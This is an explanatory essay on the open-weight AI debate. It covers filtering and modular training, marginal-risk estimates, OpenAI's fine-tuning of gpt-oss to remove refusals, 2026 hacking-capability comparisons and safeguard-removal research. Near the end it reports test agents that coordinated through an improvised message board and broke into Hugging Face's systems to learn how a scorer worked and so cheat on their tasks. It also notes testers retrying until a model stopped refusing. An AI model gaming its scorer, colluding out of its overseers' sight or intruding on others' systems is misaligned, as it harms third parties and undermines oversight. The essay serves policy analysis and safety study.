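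Amodei made the signers sound more certain than they were. They wrote that openness "may" be important to safety. They said that defenders need good models, which he could accept, but never claimed that defenders gain more than attackers. For highly capable models, though, their opposition to restrictions makes sense only if the benefits to defenders outweigh the help to attackers, and they did not try to show this. They discussed cybersecurity at some length but did not mention biology, where the case for openness is harder to make.

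The remaining dispute over distillation is about which kinds should count as illicit. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to copy a model's abilities without authorisation. That clearly covers a network of fake accounts, but it is less clear how to treat a start-up that pays for a closed model under its own name and trains a small rival on the answers. Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Nextgov that policymakers needed to clarify which distillation is legal. Alon Yamin, who runs a plagiarism-detection company, thought the practice would be hard to police, and noted that critics accuse the large laboratories of training on copyrighted work without permission themselves.

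The most important dispute is over mandatory testing. Amodei did not say in his reply what should happen to a model that fails, but six weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier releases that fail independent safety tests. Suppose two models, one closed and one open, could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer of the closed model might pass by monitoring its users and limiting the riskiest functions to vetted biologists. The developer of the open model can do neither, so the test, like the release criteria that Surman proposed in 2023, could work as a ban on publishing the most capable models while leaving closed versions on sale.

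Such a ban might be justified if the danger is real, and it would be much narrower than the one Amodei rejected. Open-model companies would still have reason to fear it, especially if it bound American developers but left Moonshot free to publish.

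## Whether outside scrutiny makes AI models safer

Mozilla's coalition in 2023 and the companies that signed the 2026 letter both expected openness to make AI safer, as they believed it had done for software. Mozilla and its co-signers called openness "an antidote, not a poison". The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) makes the comparison with software most fully. The foundation, which supports open-source projects and signed the 2026 letter, estimates that 76–99% of commercial codebases contain open-source code, and attributes this wide use to anyone being able to inspect the code and fix its flaws. The figure is poor evidence about security, because companies also use open-source code to save money.

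### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Outside scrutiny makes a product safer only if outsiders get access to it and find a flaw, somebody fixes the flaw, and users receive the fix. Each of these steps works differently for an open-weight model than for open-source software. If a programmer reads the published code of a web server and notices that an overlong password crashes it, the programmer can correct the faulty line, the project's maintainers can release a new version, and website owners can install it.

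| Step | Open-source software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | Anyone can read the code | Anyone can download the weights, but the training data often stays private |
| Find the flaw | Read the code and test the program | Test the model and measure its internal activity; nobody can read the weights |
| Fix it | Change the faulty lines | Train the model further, which may not remove the fault and may damage something else |
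| Deliver the fix | Users install the new version | Honest users may switch, but attackers can keep the old copy |

The last step works best when the flaw hurts the people who have to install the fix. The owner of a website that keeps crashing wants the fix, as does a hospital whose model invents symptoms in patients' records or a company whose AI agent ignores instructions. But someone who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to replace it with a safer one. The comparison with software is therefore fairly good for faults that hurt a model's own users, but poor for misuse.

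Outside scrutiny can also work on a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier one. The testers did not need the weights, because the fault showed up in ordinary conversation. If they had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the old one.

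Even honest users may miss a fix, because many run a version that somebody else adapted from the original, and correcting the original does not change the adapted copies. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 1.57 million repositories for generative models on Hugging Face in November 2024. Casper and colleagues estimate that working out which models descend from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods.

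One safety advantage of a downloaded model is that it never changes without warning, so a hospital that has tested it can rely on the results for as long as it keeps that copy. A closed model's developer may update it overnight, and the update might introduce a problem, as one did with GPT-4o.

The comparison holds best for the software around a model. The Linux Foundation points out that an AI agent also depends on its "harness", the code that gives the model information and carries out its actions. Programmers can read and repair a harness like any other program. However, an open harness can run a closed model, so this argument supports publishing the harness but not the weights.

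### What researchers do with weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how much research depends on access to a model's weights. It covers more than 250 publications that needed the weights and more than 130 that used closed models. CSET sorted the work into eight uses. Five were possible only with the weights, two mostly needed them, and one did not need them. The uses that needed weights included compressing a model, combining it with others, and measuring how well it runs on particular hardware. These make models cheaper or more capable, so the count is better evidence that weights help research in general than that they help safety research.

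Some safety research needs access to a model's internals. François and colleagues point to Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google published for its open Gemma 2 models. The tools break down a running model's activity into features that people may be able to interpret, such as one that responds to a particular topic. Other research needs only the probabilities behind each answer, for example to calculate some standard measures of a safety filter's accuracy, but services such as GPT-4's did not provide them.

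Published weights have been especially useful for checking claims about safeguards. Researchers who design safeguards for open models often report that they survive further training on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers tested the safeguards, Casper and colleagues found, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. (A step is one update of the weights, usually based on several examples.)

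*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made a similar check of models that another team had trained on data without toxic and other harmful text and then published. When attacked, those models did not consistently resist tampering better than models trained on everything. A company that relied on the original results would have been overconfident, so the check is a real benefit of openness. But it only showed that a safeguard was weak, which is easier than supplying a strong one.

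Permission to download a model also doesn't guarantee permission to test it. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers of open models do not consistently protect good-faith testers from legal action, and some hinder testing through legal or technical means.

### Access without publication

A developer can let researchers examine a model more closely without publishing it. The simplest way is to give a small group early access. The developer can also keep the model closed but let customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers, where their activity can be monitored. Both methods give the developer a chance to find problems before a release it cannot reverse.

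More elaborate methods are less ready for use. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's. The two parts exchange data for every word or so of the answer, which slows the model down. Attackers can also reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and nobody yet knows how hard this would be for large ones. Developers could also publish an encrypted model that works only with inputs they have encrypted. Current versions handle tens of millions of parameters, whereas gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion.

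Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, propose shared standards that would tighten as models become more capable. In some high-stakes fields, only verified users could get the weights, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases. This would let independent researchers do most of what they do with published weights. But one leak would make the weights public, and if developers chose the verified users, they could leave out their critics.

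### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards that developers add late in training. A model that never learned dangerous material should be harder to misuse, so O'Brien and colleagues tried removing that material from the data before training began. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models.

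The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A keyword search picked out documents with at least two terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. The stricter filter removed all of these documents. The milder one passed some of them to a small AI classifier, which let harmless biology back in during the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

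The team measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a test of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

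The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, which the University of Oxford (2025) describes as up to 25,000 papers. This was more than ten times better than earlier safeguards. Training on unrelated text undid the best of those earlier methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

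O'Brien and colleagues doubted that this was enough on its own, because anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could probably run thousands. They thought finding good training material might be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make. A government or a rich terrorist group could afford that, but many amateurs could not.

The method has other limits:

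- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. The researchers had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could see the abstract. A second safeguard helped, but no combination withstood both supplied documents and further training.
- Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.
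- The models were small and weak by the standards of 2025, and multiple-choice questions do not measure whether someone could make a weapon.

Results from a larger model are less encouraging. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) reports that OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering ineffective. They could not say exactly why filtering worked in one case but not the other, partly because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed.

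If outside researchers find dangerous knowledge in a published model, filtering it out would mean training a new model from the beginning, and the old one would still be available. Outsiders can do more good before training, by finding out which filtering methods are effective. O'Brien and colleagues used a public training dataset and published their models and code so that others could check their work, but out of caution they withheld the documents that their filter had removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the study, told Fortune that few public groups can afford such research and that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about theirs.

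### Removable modules

A filter produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that wants to sell virology help to vetted laboratories and publish a version without it has to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both from one round of training. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company that did the research with Anthropic. Amodei mentioned this work in his reply to the 2026 letter.

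A training method called GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the general weights learn from only some. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete before publishing the rest. The researchers used four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language), so one round of training could produce 16 versions of the model with different modules kept.

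Roland and colleagues compared each version with an ordinary model trained on everything. Their measure was

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict text equally well ÷ its full training.

A ratio of 1 means a version predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model does. A ratio of 0.6 means it predicts that text only as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a first experiment on children's stories sorted by theme, GRAM scored 0.95 on the themes it was meant to keep, and filtering scored 0.96. On one theme both were meant to forget, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Neither score was near zero, probably because a model that has learned English from other stories can predict much of any story.

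GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half of the training data labelled, an ordinary filter let the unlabelled virology through, and the average score on subjects the model was meant to forget was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This matters because nobody can label the whole internet accurately. The researchers think that once a module has started to specialise, it absorbs most of the similar text that follows, but they have not confirmed this.

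They repeated the main experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between subjects kept and subjects removed grew with size, which is encouraging, though they trained the largest models only once. Their test of whether someone could restore the missing knowledge was much easier than the one in *Deep Ignorance* because it used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many. They expected a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

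Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production version of Claude and is not sure it ever will. Some abilities may also be impossible to separate. A cybersecurity module might hold knowledge programmers need to protect their own systems, so a model published without that module would be less useful to them.

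If the method worked on the most capable models, it would weaken the objection that mandatory testing amounts to a ban on publishing them. A developer whose full model failed a biology test could remove one module and publish the rest. Until someone shows that this works at full scale, a regulator cannot assume that developers can do it.

### What developers report

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open models, in five groups. They also checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different organisation, as of October 2025.

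| Kind of safeguard | Example of an unsolved problem | Reports that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing safer training data | Filtering in many languages without losing useful text | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | Removing dangerous knowledge without harming other abilities | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | Deciding which attacks to test when nobody can test them all | 1 |
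| Releasing the model in stages | Keeping hidden parts of a split model secret | 0 |
| Tracing where copies and variants go | Marking a model so that the mark survives later changes | 0 |

A developer may use a safeguard without reporting it, and some of the six mentions of training data were only a few sentences long. The table also leaves out anything developers have published since October 2025. Even so, the table is awkward for supporters of the 2026 letter, whose signers argued that openness lets many people test models and develop safeguards. Five of the ten organisations (Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) later signed the letter. Only OpenAI had reported testing its model against deliberate tampering. Casper and colleagues, who think the world needs both open and closed models, want developers to publish their safety methods and test results as well as their weights.

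### The Columbia Convening's agenda

Supporters of openness have a safety programme of their own. In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 people to San Francisco, among them staff of Meta, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face, for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. A working group of twelve had spent six weeks preparing. François and colleagues set out the resulting research agenda, which has five parts:

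- ways for the communities that AI affects to help shape safety tools
- better filters for harmful content, since existing ones mostly handle English text
- a guide to open safety tools and the gaps between them
- safeguards for AI agents
- harms that common definitions of safety leave out, including the use of AI in war

The participants started from the view that no model is safe in every setting. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) reports that they worked through cases such as an agent that chooses a babysitter or books a holiday. An agent's actions may each look harmless but do damage in combination, so a filter that checks one message at a time can miss the problem. They also identified specific gaps, such as the lack of an open benchmark for testing whether a model was safe for children. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, a project that builds free safety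 tools.

This agenda suits developers who want their products to be safe but lack the money or expertise to ensure it. François and colleagues argue that carelessness and unsuitable uses cause many of today's most pressing harms and get too little attention in the debate about openness. Their example is medical transcription software that added invented treatments to patients' records.

It offers much less protection against someone determined to do harm, because anyone who runs a model privately can switch off its content filter. The working group deliberately concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. It also left out most changes to the training process, though it did include removing images of child sexual abuse from datasets. Biderman attended the convening, and nine months later she and her co-authors published *Deep Ignorance*, which addressed the part of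 the problem that the agenda had left out.

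## How much risk an open release adds

Someone determined to misuse an open model can remove its safeguards, but supporters of open models reply that the same person could often do the harm without the model. The March 2024 letter to the Commerce Secretary therefore asked the government to assess marginal risk, the harm that a release adds.

A month before that letter, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explained how to assess the risk an open release adds. At least three of its 25 authors (Pineau, Song and Narayanan) later signed the letter, but the paper's method does not always favour open models.

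### Six steps

The method has six steps. The table applies them to one of the paper's two worked examples, the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Step | What it involves | Findings for altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Say who would misuse the model, and how | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Find out how much harm occurs without open models | People have long used Photoshop for this, and users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images with older AI |
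| 3. Existing defences | Describe what already limits the harm | Social media companies can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Marginal risk | Look for evidence that open models add to the harm | Users can adapt an open model to a particular person with little skill, and several real cases have done clear harm |
| 5. New defences | Judge how easily society could respond | Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can remove them all, but websites can remove versions made for this purpose |
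| 6. Uncertainty | State the assumptions | Safeguards on future models will not affect those already published |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here and that good defences are hard to find. They rated the marginal risk as low in their other example, automated searching for flaws in software, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use them too, and there was no known case of anyone successfully misusing an open model in this way. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not change the balance dramatically. Those assumptions need rechecking with each generation of models.

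Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Four of them, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, contained no evidence of marginal risk. For example, an open model may give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but much of it is already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to such information. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong about the danger.

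The method has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The paper also leaves out AI takeover, so a low marginal risk of misuse would not reassure someone whose main fear is loss of control.

### Putting numbers on it

For a single kind of misuse, marginal risk comes to

added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the open model − chance with the best alternative) × harm per success

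The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| | Ransomware | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 0.2 (one every five years) |
| Chance of success with the best alternative | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success with the open model | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Harm per success | $4 million | 1 million deaths |
| Added harm a year | $20 million | 200 deaths |

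The ransomware column means five more successful attacks every year, which investigators could count. The pandemic column means one more pandemic every 5,000 years on average. Nobody could check that estimate against experience, so it is more reasonable to demand evidence of actual harm for ransomware than for pandemics.

The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, but an easier tool may tempt more people to try. If the release raised ransomware attempts from 1,000 to 1,200, there would be 30 successes a year instead of 20, and the added harm would double to $40 million.

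How much risk an open release adds depends heavily on what counts as an attacker's best alternative, which might be a search engine, an older open model, or a closed model whose safeguards they would have to get past. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that those safeguards work.

### A baseline that moves

Once a developer publishes a model, it becomes one of the alternatives for judging the next release. Suppose ten open models come out in turn, and each adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it. The total risk is then

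1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

times what it was at the start. It has gone up by about 63%, although all ten developers could truthfully report a small increase. Researchers at OpenAI recognised this problem in Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach dangerous levels "without any clear step change".

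Comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2024, would show the cumulative rise. But the developer of the tenth model cannot undo the first nine releases, and withholding its own model prevents only the last 5% increase. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure for a developer deciding alone, while a government that could make a rule for all ten developers should look at the total.

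### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues did their study before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to make a known biological threat. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

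The researchers played the part of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

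OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that it had placed below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training made little difference, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

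The study was unusually thorough for an open release, but two of its comparisons are biased in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues did not train the rival open models for misuse, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that would comply with harmful requests. Real attackers would have had to get past o3's safeguards, so gpt-oss may have added more to their abilities than this comparison suggests.

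OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued.

### What open models could do in 2026

The most detailed recent measurements are for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. On 70 shorter tasks it matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A long run cost about $46, compared with $85 for either Opus model. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. When another Chinese open model, DeepSeek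 V4-Pro, refused a task, they simply tried again until it complied.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly worse than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the British and American test that July, while top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

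Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 is a closed Anthropic model from June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before the release. If so, the model still kept a great deal of hacking ability. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation, and the simulations AISI used in July had no active defenders, so success in them does not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

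Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

All these results concern the chance of success, which is only one part of the formula. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had come out with open weights in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level and that, more than a month later, there was little public evidence of change. Then a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he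 was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word. A month or two is a short trial because attackers need time to adopt a tool. Victims also may never learn which model an attacker used.

There is less public evidence about biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. OpenAI had treated a closed product as High in biology a year earlier, so an open model only a few months behind the frontier has probably reached that level too. This inference relies on different tests and doesn't measure what a novice could do.

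### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed ones. He counted from the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

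Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models.

The lag in general ability has gone up and down without clearly shrinking. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives a slightly longer gap in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. The hacking lag did shrink, by AISI's measurements, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July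 2026. In December, AISI thought it had stayed broadly the same since July.

Short estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train on. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

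AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. When a closed model becomes much better at finding software flaws, defenders who have access to it can repair their systems before an open model catches up. If the lag falls from six months to three, defenders have half as long to do this.

A short lag also lowers the marginal risk of publishing a frontier model, because somebody else would soon publish one as good. The release then adds harm only until that other model would have appeared. In the ransomware example, the open model added $20 million of harm a year. The release accounts for about $17 million of harm if an equally good open model would have appeared ten months later, but only $5 million if it would have appeared after three.

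This reasoning supports release by a developer who is ahead of the other open models, but it does not make the models that caught up any safer. Compared with closed models, whose safeguards stop some attackers, an open model adds more risk as its capabilities approach theirs. If every developer releases a model because a rival soon will, the baseline for judging added risk rises faster.

### The value of waiting

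A developer can publish a model's weights later but can never take them back once they are public. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when publishing at once would do more good than harm on average.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model will be useful for two years and bring $100 million of benefits a year. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would also do $350 million of harm a year. Six months of testing or use would show whether it is dangerous.

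| Choice | Result if safe (80%) | Result if dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +$200 million | −$500 million | +$60 million |
| Test for six months, then publish only if safe | +$150 million | 0 | +$120 million |
| Offer the model as a service now, and withdraw it if dangerous | +$200 million | −$125 million | +$135 million |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is worth twice as much. This is because publication can't be reversed. In the third row, where the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it immediately is best. Supporters of open weights would object that a service brings fewer benefits than a model people can own. Accounting for that would lower the figures in the third row but would not change the comparison between publishing now and publishing later.

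Delaying the release of a model's weights is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime, and it is less useful if a rival publishes an equivalent model first. A developer can learn something by offering the model as a service before publishing the weights. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. Even a short gap allows some outside testing. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights. But a couple of weeks is too short to find out how criminals will use a model.

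### Waiting for the first incident

Scott Alexander argues for a different kind of waiting, where people worried about AI hold off on restrictions until something goes wrong. He published *Open Questions On Open Weights* on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, after the companies' open letter. He is neutral about open weights and doubts they can last, but he values them as the only way for people to own an AI outright.

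His argument is mostly about politics. He thinks the public resents any burden of preparing for a disaster, then demands drastic action after the first "foreshock", as it did after the September 11 attacks and Covid. He expects a campaign for early limits to fail because the coalition for open weights is so strong, and to use up the influence of people worried about AI. He would save that influence for dangers where waiting for the first incident would leave it too late to act.

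He puts takeover by a superintelligent AI in that category, because such an AI would hide its plans until it was ready to win. He thinks open weights add little to this danger. If companies learn to make closed models safe, those models will be about six months ahead and can help people prepare for dangerous open ones.

Alexander thinks crime will give more warning. If criminals use open models for hacking, the damage may reach billions of dollars, but he expects the government to act long before the internet collapses. He thinks bioterrorism will also give warning, because the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and he expects that to be enough for a ban.

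The strongest counterargument, as he acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly. There may be no attack at all during the period when AI helps only a little, and then the first one could be enormous. Suppose that period lasts two years, and that attempts come at random about once every five years. The chance of no attempt during the period is

e^(−2/5) ≈ 67%.

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. At one attempt a year, the chance of no warning falls to e^(−2), or about 14%. Both rates are guesses, but 14% is a large risk when the first attack might kill millions. He also expects hacking to alarm the public sooner. It may, but a government could respond by restricting only the models that are good at hacking and do nothing about biology.

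A ban after the first incident would also leave all previously published models in circulation. Alexander's plan therefore works only if those models can help with a small attack but not a huge one, and if attackers cannot improve them much. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss only partly supports the second condition. Extra training added little to the model's hacking ability but substantially raised its scores on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer.

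## Whether open models help defenders more than attackers

Alexander's plan to wait for a first incident is safer if defenders can limit the damage, and many supporters of open models expect broad access to help defenders do that. But anyone can download an open model, so defenders can't count on getting it first. Open models therefore favour defence only if defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

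### The race between repair and attack

Defending against a software flaw takes three steps: finding it, fixing it and installing the fix. Defending against a new virus is similar. Scientists identify it, a company develops a vaccine, and health services get the vaccine to people. An attacker who is ready before defenders complete the last step can still do harm.

AI may speed up some of these steps and not others. The numbers in this table are invented.

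| | Without AI | AI halves everything except installation | AI halves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 60 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Write the fix | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Install the fix | 60 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Defenders finish after | 150 days | 105 days | 75 days |
| Attackers are ready after | 120 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Time exposed | 30 days | 45 days | 15 days |

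In the middle column, both sides use the same model, which halves the attackers' work. Machines are exposed for longer than before because their owners install fixes no faster. Faster installation would solve much of the problem. If defenders got the model 45 days before attackers did, the exposure in that column would fall to zero.

Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. WordPress, a program that runs many websites, received an emergency patch on 17 July 2026, and attacks on the flaw began about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

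### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open models most often cite a case from the same month. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual refusals turned off, and meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers, found that about 1,200 agents made contact through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and were looking for ways to cheat.

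Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, according to extracts from its technical timeline in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. METR's researchers concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Their evidence on this point is better because they could read the agents' reasoning, though they had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents".

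The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, and it told Hugging Face the next day. Until then, Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing who was responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company responded after its AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff had to interpret a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading closed models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

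Hugging Face staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected, and neither the log nor the credentials in it left the company. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

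### Refusals and verified access

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. He added that Fable would not proofread his article about it. Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that companies should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

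Hugging Face's narrower reading of the case is better. The case shows that refusals can block a defender at a bad moment, but it is weak evidence on whether open models help defenders more than attackers, since GLM-5.2 would have helped an attacker just as readily.

Closed models could also serve defenders if their developers checked customers' identities in advance and relaxed the filters for people who defend computer systems. To the extent that the filters work, they would still block attackers but not defenders, an advantage no open model can offer. METR's investigation of the attack suggests that such arrangements can work. Its researchers used about $400,000 of free credits for AI services, and OpenAI gave them unusually high usage limits so they could get through more than a thousand long transcripts.

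However, verified access has weaknesses that would have mattered to Hugging Face. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and a company that applies for access after a break-in may get it too late. Hugging Face would also have sent an outside supplier a log containing live credentials. The supplier's model might be unavailable, as Fable was to Anthropic's customers for several weeks, or the supplier might have caused the attack. In mid-July, Hugging Face could have sent its evidence to OpenAI without knowing that the attacking agents were OpenAI's.

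Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank would qualify easily, but an unpaid programmer who maintains a widely used tool might not, nor might a hospital in a country that the US government distrusts.

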